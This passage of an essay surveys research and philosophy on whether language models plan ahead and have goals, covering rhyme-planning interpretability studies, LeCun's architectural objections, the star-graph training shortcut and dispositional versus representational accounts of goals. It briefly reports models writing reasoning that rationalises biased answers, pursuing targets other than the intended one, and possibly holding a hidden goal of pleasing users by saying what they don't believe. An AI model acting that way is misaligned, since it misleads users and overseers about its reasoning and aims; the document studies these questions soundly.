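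| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Last word or line break, whichever worked better | The rhyme, and whether the rest of the line favours it | All plan |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | End of the first line | The rhyme, and whether the rest of the line favours it | Larger models plan forward but not backward |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Last word and line break separately | The rhyme | Only Gemma-3-27B relies on the line break |

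Studies of the same models mostly agree in what they observe. In Gemma3 27B, Maar and colleagues' steering and Ma and Rui's patching both worked at the line break. In the Qwen3 and Llama models, both groups found that the last word controls the rhyme and the line break hardly matters. But Maar and colleagues accept either position as the site of a plan, while Ma and Rui say that a model which relies on the last word is merely conditioning on it. Hanna and Ameisen's Qwen results fit both descriptions. Most of the apparent disagreement over Qwen3 would disappear if all three groups used the same definition of a planning site.

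Studies disagree about backward planning in Qwen3. Maar and colleagues found that the second line favours its rhyme in every model, while Hanna and Ameisen found no clear sign that it does. The tests differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, which made any hint in the second easier to detect. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word, which could have hidden a weak effect from the rest of the line. Their other results leave room for a small effect. Without steering, the model produced the original rhyme nearly 100% of the time after the original line, but only about 60% of the time after the steered one. Hanna and Ameisen warn that the 100% is inflated because they had selected couplets that the model rhymed correctly.

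Maar and colleagues' result also has a weakness. First lines that end in "night" or "light" are probably more often about evenings and lamps than lines that end in "brick". If the second line stays on the same subject, the model may favour an "-ight" word without preparing for a rhyme. Steering towards "-ight" doesn't fully rule this out, since a vector averaged over such lines could encode some of their subject matter as well as their sound. Pairs of near-synonyms like Ma and Rui's would be a better control, but nobody has yet combined them with a check on the words in between. For now, the most reasonable reading is that Qwen3 does at most a little backward planning in couplets.

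Whether Gemma-2-2B appears to plan rhymes depends heavily on the method used. Nainani and colleagues looked for features that point to a specific word. This criterion can exclude a feature that represents a rhyming sound, because the word the model eventually chooses may not be among that feature's highest-scoring tokens. They did find features for sounds in the couplet they analysed, but the features for "habit" had no effect until the end. They also report on only one couplet from this model, whereas Maar and colleagues averaged over a thousand per rhyme family. A slight tendency to prepare for rhymes could show up in an average but not in one line. The two findings are therefore compatible, and a model of this size might plan weakly for sounds without ever planning for words.

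Some differences between models remain whichever definition of a plan one chooses. Ma and Rui applied the same method to all 14 models, and Gemma-3-27B stood out. Size alone doesn't explain this, since the much larger Llama-3 70B shows no effect at the line break, while Maar and colleagues could steer the much smaller Gemma2 9B there. One feature in Gemma2 9B is active on words that rhyme with "night" and again at the line break after the first line, but not after the second, when no rhyme is due. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is not active at the line break. Nobody has established what in the design or training of the Gemma models accounts for these differences.

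Even in Gemma3 27B, the line break isn't essential. When Maar and colleagues blocked the second line's attention to just the line break or just the first line's last word, the model still rhymed and prepared for its rhymes well. Performance collapsed only when they blocked both. The model seems to store the rhyme in both places and can use either, so the transfer that Ma and Rui describe is probably incomplete.

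No other group can run the comparison on Haiku. The change from "like a starving" to "a powerful" is evidence of backward planning, whichever position the model uses. But Lindsey and colleagues didn't examine the last word of the first line, so Haiku, like Gemma, may also use information stored there.

### Do these models compare alternatives?

Haiku had both "rabbit" and "habit" active before it began its line, which might suggest that it weighed one against the other. Similarly, when the base version of Gemma-2-2B was asked to write a program for the tetrahedral numbers (the number of balls in a triangular pyramid), it had features for two incompatible continuations. Some led to "2", which belongs to the correct formula n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6, and others led to a minus sign and the wrong formula 1 + 2(n − 1). The model wrote the wrong formula, but it wrote the correct one when Nainani and colleagues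 suppressed the features for the minus sign.

This may be fairly common, given the evidence mentioned earlier that models keep information about correct continuations they do not use. Researchers found this evidence by compressing models' activations into short codes and measuring how much information the codes shared with possible continuations. They did this for artificial grammars, path-finding problems and ordinary text.

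A model can hold two candidate words without comparing them. The preceding text may activate the words to different degrees, with the model writing the most active one. Suppressing "rabbit" would then lead it to write "habit", as Lindsey and colleagues observed. In the Gemma example, the model chose a formula that doesn't work, so it did not choose by reliably checking the result. To test for explicit search, researchers could look for a representation of how well the line would turn out if it ended in "habit", and see whether lowering that estimate made the model switch to "rabbit". None of the couplet studies ran this test. They are evidence for latent planning in some models, but they leave open whether any of those models search, as the look-ahead experiments do for chess networks.

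### From one rhyme to many steps

A couplet is easy to plan. The last word is usually only about eight tokens away, and the form fixes roughly where it goes and how it must sound. The rest of the line can have almost any subject and grammar. In the three-block puzzle, by contrast, the last move determines which first move is possible, and in longer puzzles each step limits the ones around it.

Success with rhymes is also weak evidence of planning in other tasks, because models seem to learn to plan separately for different tasks. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and they suggest that a model learns to plan where planning most improves its predictions. When they asked Qwen-3 models to choose between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", a task almost identical in form to choosing between "a" and "an", even the best model chose "la" in no more than 60% of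 the cases that required it, and few planning features were active. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry rhymes to the second line but contribute little when the model answers questions.

The programming tasks come somewhat closer to ordinary planning, since the feature for "sort" determined how the solution began. But the target was a single token, and the method tests for only one at a time. The model might produce a whole algorithm by setting several such targets one after another, or by following one plan that links them, and the experiments can't distinguish between these possibilities.

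The best evidence that an ending can shape a much longer stretch of text comes from chains of thought. Maar and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023), who biased models towards wrong answers and found that the models often wrote reasoning that justified those answers. The conclusion seems to have guided the reasoning before it, which resembles backward planning over many sentences. But this evidence is behavioural, and the prompt had pushed the model towards the answer. It shows that a model can write towards a conclusion it has been given, though the reasoning need not contain any intermediate goals.

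The models in these studies are also small or old by current standards. Hanna and Ameisen traced features only in models of up to 14 billion parameters, partly because the tools weren't available for larger open models. They found that planning several tokens ahead was rare even at that size. Most of the measures improved as models grew, so the weak results are a poor guide to the largest current models, but the trend doesn't show that those models make long plans.

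A convincing test of a longer plan would have to check whether each step depends on the one after it. Suppose a model solves a puzzle in four moves. Before it writes anything, researchers would change its representation of the fourth move, then check whether its representations of the third and second moves change to suit, and whether it makes a different first move. If only the fourth move changed, the model would have represented the last move without working out the moves that lead to it, as a poet might choose a rhyme before thinking about the rest of the line.

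## Can architecture or training objective rule out planning and goals?

There are four common arguments that language models cannot plan or have goals because of how developers build or train them, whatever the models turn out to do. None of the four rules out planning or goals in every sense of those words. The first is that a model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so it has no room to search. Fixed computation does limit what a single forward pass can do. The second is that a model's errors accumulate as the text gets longer, and the third is that it cannot take back a token it has produced. The fourth is that a system trained only to predict text can have no goal except prediction.

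### Fixed computation per token

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, set out the computation argument in a March 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He said the computation behind an answer is the size of the network multiplied by the number of tokens in the answer, whether the question is easy, hard or impossible, whereas people spend longer on harder problems. LeCun reserves "planning" for deliberate thought that uses an internal model of the world to compare options, as a chess player does against a strong opponent. He excludes what an experienced driver does without thinking.

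Kambhampati (2024) uses the same fact to support his claim about retrieval. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, he describes a model as reconstructing a likely completion word by word. Because the model spends no longer per token on a question that no algorithm can answer than on an easy one, he infers that it is guessing. In *Can LLMs Really Reason and Plan?*, published in Communications of the ACM, he adds that nothing in how people train and use these models suggests they can do principled reasoning.

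The computation per token grows with the length of the text, because attention has more earlier tokens to compare. But the number of layers is fixed, and this limits how many steps can happen one after another. If a calculation needs 100 steps, each of which depends on the one before, and there is no shortcut, a 36-layer network that does one step per layer cannot finish it in one pass.

The sampling loop removes this limit, but only through the text. Attention lets each layer use what lower layers computed at earlier positions, but a result from the top layer can return to the bottom layer only as the chosen token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, one token carries at most about 17 bits. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of working can therefore do a very long serial calculation, but it has to pass the intermediate results through the text in these small pieces.

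LeCun's formula allows for this, since the total grows with the number of tokens. Yet he predicted in 2024 that systems able to plan their answers would have a design extremely different from autoregressive models. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025) attributes the later gains on reasoning and planning tasks to having models do more work at run time and training them further on intermediate tokens. Neither change requires giving up token-by-token generation.

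LeCun also allowed that generating many candidate answers and choosing the best is a form of optimisation, but he called it "horribly inefficient" compared with gradually adjusting an abstract representation of the answer before putting it into words. That may well be true, but the process is still a search.

### When the number of layers settles the matter

The number of layers rules out solving a task in a single pass if the task provably needs more serial steps than the network has. The proof must cover every possible method. In the town with 50 junctions on each side, the search that passes distances between neighbouring junctions needed 98 layers. A different method keeps a distance for every pair of junctions. Its first layer joins single roads into routes of up to two roads, its second joins those into routes of up to four, and so on. Seven layers cover routes of up to 128 roads, so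 the task doesn't require 98 layers, although this method must store over six million numbers.

Theorists have proved limits of this kind for idealised transformers (the type of network behind most language models), although many of the proofs rely on the unproven assumption that certain classes of computation differ. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) and Feng and colleagues (2023) for the related result that transformers can express more kinds of computation if they generate a chain of thought.

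Such a limit restricts the size of the problems a network can solve, but it doesn't show that the network never plans. The network's speed on unanswerable questions is also weak evidence, because no program can answer all of them, however long it runs.

Evidence that a single pass plans must come from activations, not from the sampling loop. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) tested how well activations in a chain of thought predict the tokens up to eight places ahead. The right token was among the top five guesses more than half the time for the next two steps, and accuracy generally fell after that. The researchers found no sign of a precise plan for the whole solution early on. A single pass thus seems to look ahead a short way, which fits the evidence that some models prepare a later word.

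### Errors over a long text

LeCun's second argument is that every new token has some chance of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones. If that chance is e for every token, errors are independent, and the model can never recover, the probability that a text of n tokens is still on track is

(1 − e)ⁿ

With an error rate of 1% per token, the chance of success is about 37% after 100 tokens and about 0.004% after 1,000. Halving the error rate only doubles the length a model can reach with the same chance of success. The repair agent described earlier, whose run took 10,000 tokens, would need an error rate of about one token in 14,000 to have even a 50% chance of success.

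Fridman asked whether the truth might correct the model's drift, since it is common in the training data. LeCun replied that developers can train a model to answer perhaps 80% of what people ask, but that the remaining questions are too varied to cover. He expects the drift to continue on those questions.

The arithmetic is right, so whether the argument holds depends on its assumptions. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) identifies three: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and the model cannot recover from them. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption".

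The assumption that errors are independent matters more than the assumption that their rate is constant. Suppose a model makes errors in 1% of its tokens on average, but they all fall in one text out of ten, where the rate is 10%. The other nine texts contain no errors, whether they are 100 tokens long or 1,000. Errors would cluster like this if they came mostly from hard questions. If instead the rate varies from token to token but still averages 1%, and errors stay independent, the chance of an error-free text is slightly lower than the formula gives.

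Recovery makes the biggest difference. Suppose a model that is on track has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, and one that has gone wrong has a chance r of getting back on track. The probability that it is on track after n tokens is

r/(e + r) + [e/(e + r)] × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

If r is 5%, this comes to 83% after 100 tokens and is still 83% after 1,000. A flawless text of 1,000 tokens is as unlikely as before, but many tasks don't require one. The repair agent broke a test at step 12, undid its edit, and still finished with a working program.

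The 5% is only an illustration, and real recovery rates could be much lower. A model trained only on correct text gets little practice at correcting its own mistakes. GPT-4 did worse at graph colouring when it criticised its own solutions. Reinforcement learning can help because the model trains on its own attempts, including those that go wrong, and can still earn a high score by recovering from a mistake.

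Even if every error were fatal, the argument would be more about carrying out a plan than having one. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that the formula assumes the model usually predicts the right next token when everything before it is correct. Such a model might have learned a good plan and then made a mistake while writing it down. A person who had to carry out 1,000 steps without correcting any of them would face the same odds.

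### Tokens that cannot be taken back

The third argument compares language models with people, who plan by imagining a course of action, changing it and backtracking before they act. Bachmann and Nagarajan observe that nothing in the basic design of a language model explicitly does this, and they trace informal versions of the criticism to LeCun and to Bubeck and colleagues. If a model begins its answer to the three-block puzzle with "move A onto B", later tokens can't delete the mistake, so the answer can no longer be the shortest plan.

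The model can still put A back and finish with a valid plan. If it writes out its working before it answers, it can drop the bad idea without affecting the answer. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* also uses this against the error argument, saying that a model can reach a wrong answer in its written reasoning and then correct it. A control program can also discard a draft and restart the model from an earlier point.

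These replies apply to the whole text or the whole agent. A single pass produces one set of probabilities and has no earlier output to revise, although its internal candidate can change before the pass finishes, as Leela's preferred move did from layer to layer. The argument still applies when the format requires the model to answer too early. If a user asks for "yes" or "no" first and the reasons afterwards, the written reasons cannot improve the answer.

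### A shortcut that prevents a model from learning to plan

Bachmann and Nagarajan found a different problem, which arises during training. They designed a task that requires a small amount of lookahead and should be easy. The model receives a star-shaped graph, in which several arms lead out from a central node. The prompt lists the connections in random order, then gives the central node and the node at the end of one arm. The model has to write the path between them. A graph with three arms might look like this:

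- 17 → 4 → 52 → 8
- 17 → 31 → 66 → 90
- 17 → 25 → 13 → 71

If the goal is 90, the answer is 17, 31, 66, 90. Only the step to 31 is difficult, because 17 also leads to 4 and 25. A model could follow all three arms to see which one ends at 90. More simply, it could start at 90 and work backwards, since only 66 leads to 90 and only 31 leads to 66.

Teacher forcing gives the model an easier way to predict most of the path. When it learns to predict 66, its input already contains the correct previous node, 31, so it only has to find the connection that starts with 31. It can then predict 90 from 66 in the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

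Once the model has learned the cheat, predicting the later nodes no longer teaches it to work backwards from the goal. Only the first step still requires this, and whether the model gets that one node right provides little information for learning a procedure with several parts. If the procedure has five parts and the model could learn any of ten operations for each, there are 100,000 combinations. A combination with four correct parts would score no better than one with none, so the model can't learn the procedure one part at a time.

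The experiments used a small transformer, a larger pretrained one (GPT-2 Large) and Mamba, which is not a transformer. The researchers trained each model on up to 200,000 examples until it fitted them perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, accuracy was about 1/d, where d is the number of arms (50% with two arms, 20% with five), which is no better than choosing an arm at random. To check for the cheat, the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first node. In nearly all settings, the models followed the arm starting at that node to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

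Two changes to the training helped. Training models to write the path backwards from the goal raised accuracy sharply, even for models trained from scratch. Teacherless training replaced the correct earlier nodes in the input with a meaningless token, so the model had to work out the whole path from the graph. Most models then failed to learn even the training examples, but on some of the easier graphs, models learned them and solved new cases too. In the case the researchers examined, the model learned the later nodes first, as it would if it were working backwards.

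This failure differs from error accumulation. In LeCun's argument, each token is nearly always right, but the chance of an error grows with the length of the output. On a star graph with five arms, the model picks the wrong arm at the first step 80% of the time, then follows that arm almost perfectly. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no program that checks the output and backtracks could recover a plan from such a model. Such a program could still solve the puzzle by making the model try each arm in turn, but the program would then be doing the search.

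The result doesn't show that the architecture rules out planning, because the same networks learned the task when the path ran backwards. It also doesn't rule out that a model could solve the task with a chain of thought, by writing the path backwards first and then reversing it. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) treats the explanation as a hypothesis, and notes that teacherless training supports it, though the method worked inconsistently.

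Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same failure affects harder tasks, such as writing a story whose opening conflict depends on a backstory revealed later. Later research on latent planning suggests the failure has limits. The larger Qwen-3 models learned to write "an" because "accountant" was coming, which also requires lookahead. They may have learned this because "an" doesn't reveal "accountant", so a model still has to learn to get the noun from the description, whereas each correct node on the star graph reveals the next. If so, training on correct text can teach lookahead as long as that text doesn't make the later token trivial to predict, but nobody seems to have tested this.

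### From training objective to goal

The argument about goals often appears as a dismissive phrase, such as Gary Marcus's description of language models as "autocomplete on steroids". The philosophers Cappelen and Dever quote several such remarks in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). Like Millière and Buckner, they reply that a system that predicts text may also do other things.

A more careful argument starts from the fact that pretraining changes the weights only in ways that improve prediction. A model may need to represent people's goals to predict what they write, but it represents them only for that purpose. For example, a model given the record of a chess game may represent a player's aim of winning, but if that player has been making poor moves, the model should predict another poor one. On this view, the aim of winning belongs to the player in the text, and the model's only goal is to predict.

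This argument infers the trained system's goal from the score used in training, but systems trained on the same score might learn different goals. Suppose developers train a network to drive an ambulance and reward it for reaching the hospital, which is always in the north-east corner. One network might learn to head for the hospital and another to head for the north-east corner, and both would get perfect scores. If the hospital then moves, the first network will drive to the new location, while the second will still drive to the north-east corner. Both had the same training objective, so we can't tell from the objective alone which destination either network learned to aim for.

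For the same reason, the training objective doesn't establish that a language model has the goal of prediction. During pretraining, the next token is already fixed, and nothing the model does can make the text easier to predict. A system with the goal of prediction might be expected to act on the world to make its predictions accurate, but pretraining gives the model no practice at this.

The argument assumes that models are trained only to predict text, but most current models are also trained with reinforcement learning. This doesn't show that they plan or have goals. A model rewarded for passing tests may have learned to aim at passing them, or it may have learned habits that usually result in passing. LeCun notes that developers use a reward model to adjust the language model's weights, not to plan answers at run time, which he thinks would be more efficient.

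These replies apply to a single forward pass as well as to larger systems, because training sets the weights that every pass uses. Reinforcement learning can change what a pass computes, but it can't add layers to the network.

Cappelen and Dever go further and argue that training can give a model goals. A heart aims to circulate blood because natural selection favoured hearts that did so, and a juicer aims to make juice because somebody designed it to. They propose training as another source of aims, since it keeps weights that score well and changes those that don't. They conclude that ChatGPT aims at truth, because it learned from text whose writers were mostly trying to say true things.

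Cappelen and Dever's account seems to support the sceptic at least as well. Pretraining scores a model on how well it predicts text, whether or not the text is true. If aims come from whatever selection favours, prediction is the more obvious candidate. Cappelen and Dever answer that the intentions of the people who wrote the training text shaped the text and, through it, the model. But by that reasoning the model might also acquire the aims of novelists and propagandists.

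### "It lacks X, so it cannot have Y"

Cappelen and Dever call the general pattern behind these disputes the "Game of Lacks". A critic claims that a language model lacks some feature X, that Y requires X, and that the model therefore cannot have Y. Cappelen and Dever accept that this argument succeeds if the model does lack X and Y does require it, but they object that critics often fail to show one or the other.

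One way to defend the view that language models can plan is to argue that planning doesn't require a feature they lack. The examples mostly come from humans, since a feature can't be necessary for planning if some people plan without it. People plan the next few words of a sentence without deliberating, so that kind of planning doesn't need the extra thinking time LeCun asks for. This example wouldn't persuade LeCun, because he uses "planning" only for deliberate planning. A better reply to him is that models have the missing feature in another form. A model that can write out as much working as it needs can spend more computation on harder problems, even though no single pass does.

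Cappelen and Dever also reverse such arguments. Suppose that Smith seems to have shot Jones, and a sceptic points out that the murderer must have owned a gun. If the evidence against Smith is strong enough, we should conclude that he owned one. Similarly, if we already know that a model plans, and planning requires lookahead, we can infer that the model looks ahead.

This is a weak defense of claims about planning, because we usually observe the plan and not the process behind it. Someone who watched a star-graph model complete the correct path might think it had looked ahead, when it had guessed the first step and copied the rest. Cappelen and Dever allow that the direction of the inference should depend on which claim has better evidence.

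They also resist the comparison with Clever Hans. They imagine a mathematician who proves theorems by watching an audience react to each line he writes, and argue that at some point he is doing mathematics in an unusual way. Similarly, approximate recall could be a way of planning. But they accept that the method used by ELIZA, an early chatbot, was so inflexible that it only simulated conversation. The star-graph models seem closer to ELIZA. Without the correct first node, the models cannot choose an arm, and the description "follows whichever arm it is on" predicts everything they do.

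LeCun's more recent argument is also about something models lack. At a seminar in September 2025, he still said that autoregressive models are doomed, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. In April 2026, he described the missing piece as a world model, which predicts the state that would follow an imagined action and so can be used for planning (Brown University, 2026). In October 2026, The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reported him saying that language models do well in predictable domains such as coding and mathematics but do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions.

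This argument has a strong case that planning requires a model of what actions do, at least in the reinforcement-learning sense, where planning means computing with such a model. Whether language models lack one is an empirical question, and the answer varies by domain. GPT-4 was poor at predicting how blocks would end up after a list of moves, while Othello-GPT kept track of the board and used that information to choose its moves. Neither result could have been inferred from the fact that both networks predict the next token.

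A language model's design can sometimes rule out a particular kind of planning. If the model runs with fixed weights and nobody saves the text or activations from a conversation, it cannot carry a plan from that conversation into the next one, however well it predicts text. But an agent that saves the plan to a file can resume it the next day, and even without the file, the model might work out the same plan again from the same instructions.

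## Is a goal an internal state or a pattern of behaviour?

Two robots cross flat Arctic ice, each moving north a mile a day. One has a device that finds north and a rule to travel a mile that way every day. The other has a map showing the North Pole, and each morning it works out where the pole lies and sets off towards it. Their tracks look the same, but most people would say only the robot with the map is trying to reach the pole.

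Only some changes of circumstance would reveal the difference between the robots. If somebody carried both 100 miles to one side, they would still head for the pole, because going north leads there from anywhere. But if they came to a channel of open water, the robot with the rule would stop at the edge or drive in, while the robot with the map might go six miles east to a crossing and then turn north again.

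Suppose an engineer gives the first robot more rules, for following the edge of open water, going round ridges and stopping at the pole, until it behaves like the other robot in every condition tested. It now has the goal of reaching the pole in the dispositional sense, because it gets there in varied circumstances, but not in the representational sense, because no state inside it stands for being at the pole. Conversely, a robot with the pole on its map but very poor steering might fail at every obstacle, and so have the goal only in the representational sense.

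### The intentional stance

The dispositional view owes much to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and Frankish (2024) applies his account to chatbots in *What are large language models doing?* Dennett distinguishes three stances an observer can take to predict what a system will do. In the physical stance, the observer uses the laws of physics. In the design stance, the observer assumes that the system will work as its designer or evolution shaped it to. In the intentional stance, the observer attributes to the system the beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its needs, its history and what it can perceive, and predicts that it will act rationally on them. For example, the observer would predict that a dehydrated animal that can see a pool will go to it, but not which route it will take.

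For Dennett, if attributing beliefs and desires to a system predicts much of its behaviour reliably, the system really has them, and nobody needs to find them inside it. In one of his examples, someone says a chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The remark helps an opponent predict the program's moves, although no line of the program contains that aim. Frankish calls theories of this kind "shallow" and theories that require particular internal states "deep". Goals can still be real on a shallow theory, because the pattern in the moves exists whether or not anyone notices it.

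Dennett adds that an observer should use the intentional stance only when the other stances can't feasibly give the same predictions, and should attribute no more detail than the predictions need. The first restriction causes a difficulty because what is feasible depends on the observer. An engineer who could trace every rule in the chess program would not need to mention its aims. A defender of Dennett can reply that the pattern is still there, and that the engineer would miss it by looking only at the rules.

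### Wanting "in the behaviorist sense"

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, uses a similar idea to connect goals with ability. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023), he proposes that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He makes no claim about the AI's internal states. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to talk as though it had goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

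He argues that long tasks in the real world bring surprises that no plan covers, and a system that drifted to a new target after each one would rarely finish. A system that reliably finishes must therefore keep returning to its target, which is what he means by wanting. Returning reliably matters more in longer tasks. If a system has a 90% chance of returning to its target after each obstacle, it has a 12% chance of getting past 20 obstacles without losing its target. With a 99% chance of returning each time, that rises to 82%.

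Soares was answering people who said that language models didn't want much after all, and that those who had expected goal-driven agents should admit it. He replied that the models of the time were also bad at long tasks, and that the two facts were nearly the same. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, so by his definition they also want things more than they did. Soares concedes that his point is almost a tautology, which makes it hard to deny but also means that we can't learn from it how an agent achieves its results.

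He adds, admitting that he argues for this even less, that a system may pursue a different target from the one its developers trained it to pursue, as the ambulance did when it learned to head for the north-east corner. His own example is birth control, which showed that people had been pursuing things that used to go along with genetic fitness rather than fitness itself.

Critics object that the target can come from outside the model. Suppose a control program repeatedly prompts a language model for a way to achieve X given the latest obstacle, and carries out whatever the model suggests. The combined system keeps returning to X, but the model would have been just as helpful with Y, so the model seems to want neither. One commenter on Soares's post holds that current models do want things when suitably trained and prompted, especially inside such a control program, and that wanting comes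 in degrees.

The two sides describe different tendencies, one to return to X after each obstacle while the instructions stay the same, and the other to favour X whatever the instructions. Soares's argument supports only the first. Success on long tasks is therefore good evidence that an agent has a goal in the dispositional sense while it works, but weak evidence that the underlying model has any goal of its own.

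### Thermostats and lookup tables

A thermostat set to 20 degrees turns on the heating whenever the room is colder than that. It brings the room to 20 degrees from many starting temperatures, and it runs the boiler for longer if a door is open. Under a loose dispositional definition, it has a goal. But a warm hand on the sensor will leave the room cold, and so will unplugging the boiler. If having a goal is a matter of degree, the thermostat has one only to a small degree, because it can overcome very few kinds of obstacle.

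Dennett accepts that it may be useful to treat a thermostat as a simple system with beliefs and desires, but he would credit it at most with the belief that "the something is too something". It can't distinguish rooms or temperatures from other things, so he would not say it has beliefs about them.

A lookup table is a harder case. Suppose a robot can meet any of ten situations each day for 30 days, and its table lists the right action for every possible history. The table would need 10³⁰ entries for the last day alone. This robot could match the robot with the map in every situation, so on the dispositional view it has the goal of reaching the pole. Some people will find this absurd, because the robot only looks up answers. A defender of the view can accept the result, since an observer would still predict the robot's moves best by asking what would get it to the pole.

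Nobody could build a table of that size, and smaller ones soon fail in situations they don't cover. The ambulance's table, for example, gave good routes until one road closed. A system that keeps succeeding in situations nobody listed is probably not using a table, though it could still be following general rules like the ones the engineer added to the first robot.

We could also compare how hard it is to change where each robot goes. An engineer could redirect the robot with the map by moving one mark, but would have to rewrite a vast number of entries to redirect the robot with the table. Supporters of the representational view think the robot with the map has a goal because of that mark, while the robot with the table only behaves as if it had one.

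### What makes an internal state a goal

The map might also show the camp where the robot started, so representing a place is not enough to make it a goal. The representation also has to play the right part in choosing actions. Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, has compared states inside language models with human intentions. In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview *Iwan Williams*, he distinguishes descriptive states, whose function is to match the world, from directive states, whose function is to change it. If I find the fridge empty, I should give up my belief that there is beer in it. But if I intend to put beer in it, I should keep that intention and go to the shop. In the robot, the mark for the camp is descriptive and the mark for the pole is directive.

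Ward (2026) asks why a directive state should count as a representation and not just as a cause of behaviour. Ward answers that directive representations help explain how a system achieves a particular outcome as conditions vary. This connects the two senses of "goal", because the internal state counts as a representation on the grounds that it helps explain the pattern of behaviour.

A thermostat may pass a loose version of this test too. Its setting stands for 20 degrees and controls the boiler, so changing the setting changes the room's temperature. Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann set a stricter test in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They say a network has an internally represented goal if it represents outcomes that its behaviour could affect, predicts which plans would lead to them, and consistently uses this information to choose actions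 that lead to the outcomes it favours. A thermostat fails this test because it makes no such predictions. The robot with the map passes if it works out where each route would take it.

A language model's internal states can be hard to classify as descriptive or directive. In pretraining, a representation of "rabbit" is useful if it matches the next word in an existing text, which makes it look descriptive. But when the model generates text, the same representation causes the word to appear. Williams distinguishes two meanings of "function". If a state's function is what it causes, the "rabbit" feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku is directive. A function can also be the effect that something was selected for, as the heart was selected for pumping blood. Pretraining selects for predicting text, not producing it, so causing a word to appear may be only a side effect. Williams suggests the answer may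 depend on whether a model's training involved generating text.

Directive function is one of five marks of intention he looks for. Human intentions can also concern the distant future, and they can be abstract, like the intention to get a well-paid job. They involve commitment, which means settling on one of several incompatible options and not reopening the question without good reason. They also guide further planning, since someone who intends to travel next summer has to buy tickets.

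Besides the "rabbit" feature, Williams considers function vectors, patterns of activation that make a model carry out a particular task. Given the pairs "rich, poor" and "young, old", a model forms a vector for the task of finding opposites. When researchers inserted this vector while a model was processing only the word "common", the model answered "rare". In both cases, Williams finds some evidence of directive function, fairly good evidence of planning and a range of distances and levels of abstraction, but he thinks the evidence for commitment is the weakest. For instance, Haiku's features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the same time, which looks more like keeping two options open than settling on one.

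Later evidence weakens the case that a function vector represents a task in the abstract. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that vectors taken from open-ended questions were nearly orthogonal to (pointed in almost unrelated directions from) vectors for the same concept taken from multiple-choice questions. A vector that makes a model produce opposites may therefore represent something narrower, such as producing opposites in one format. They also found other vectors that were more stable across formats. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* raises a broader doubt about whether researchers can use these tools to classify an internal state as a belief, a desire or an intention by matching it to the role each is commonly thought to play.

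### Goldstein and Levinstein's two-part test

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein combine the two approaches. To decide whether language models have beliefs, desires and intentions, they ask whether the models have internal representations of the world and robust dispositions to act. They argue that nearly every theory of belief and desire relies on some combination of the two.

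They find strong evidence that language models have internal representations. Philosophical theories disagree about what a representation requires, so they test five conditions and argue that language models meet them all: internal states must carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, share the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. Much of their case rests on Othello-GPT, a network trained on games of Othello. Probes of its internal states misread the squares of the board only 1.7% of the time. Researchers also trained the network without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, and it played equally well in those games, which counts against simple memorisation.

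They leave open whether language models have the relevant dispositions. As evidence that they do, they cite economic games in which models changed their strategy with experience. In one game, a player proposes how to split some money and another accepts or rejects the offer. An early ChatGPT model made more generous offers if it had previously been the player receiving them. But they think instability may be the most serious threat to this view, because small changes in a prompt's wording can greatly change a model's behaviour. A system like that doesn't seem to be pursuing one goal by many means.

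Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies. Each session may produce a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or all the sessions may share one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, in which case the models sometimes say things they don't believe. Claiming that such a hidden goal exists would require independent evidence, because almost any answer can be explained afterwards as an attempt to please the user.

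In the introduction to their 2024 preprint, Goldstein and Levinstein wrote that models with both representations and dispositions to act would have beliefs and desires. The version published in July 2026 drops that sentence and describes representations and dispositions only as important aspects of having a mind. In a new passage on agents, they call the agents' performance on long programming tasks striking new evidence but list three complications: users set the agents' goals, each session starts with no memory of earlier ones, and training produces shallow tendencies that may compete with one another. They still consider it an open question whether models have dispositions to act.

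Competing tendencies are the most serious of these complications, because they make it less likely that an agent will keep pursuing the same outcome when its circumstances change. An agent can have a goal that someone else gave it, just as reaching a customer's chosen destination is a courier's goal during the delivery. Lack of memory limits how long a goal can last, but an agent can still have one during a session, and saved files can partly make up for the missing memory.

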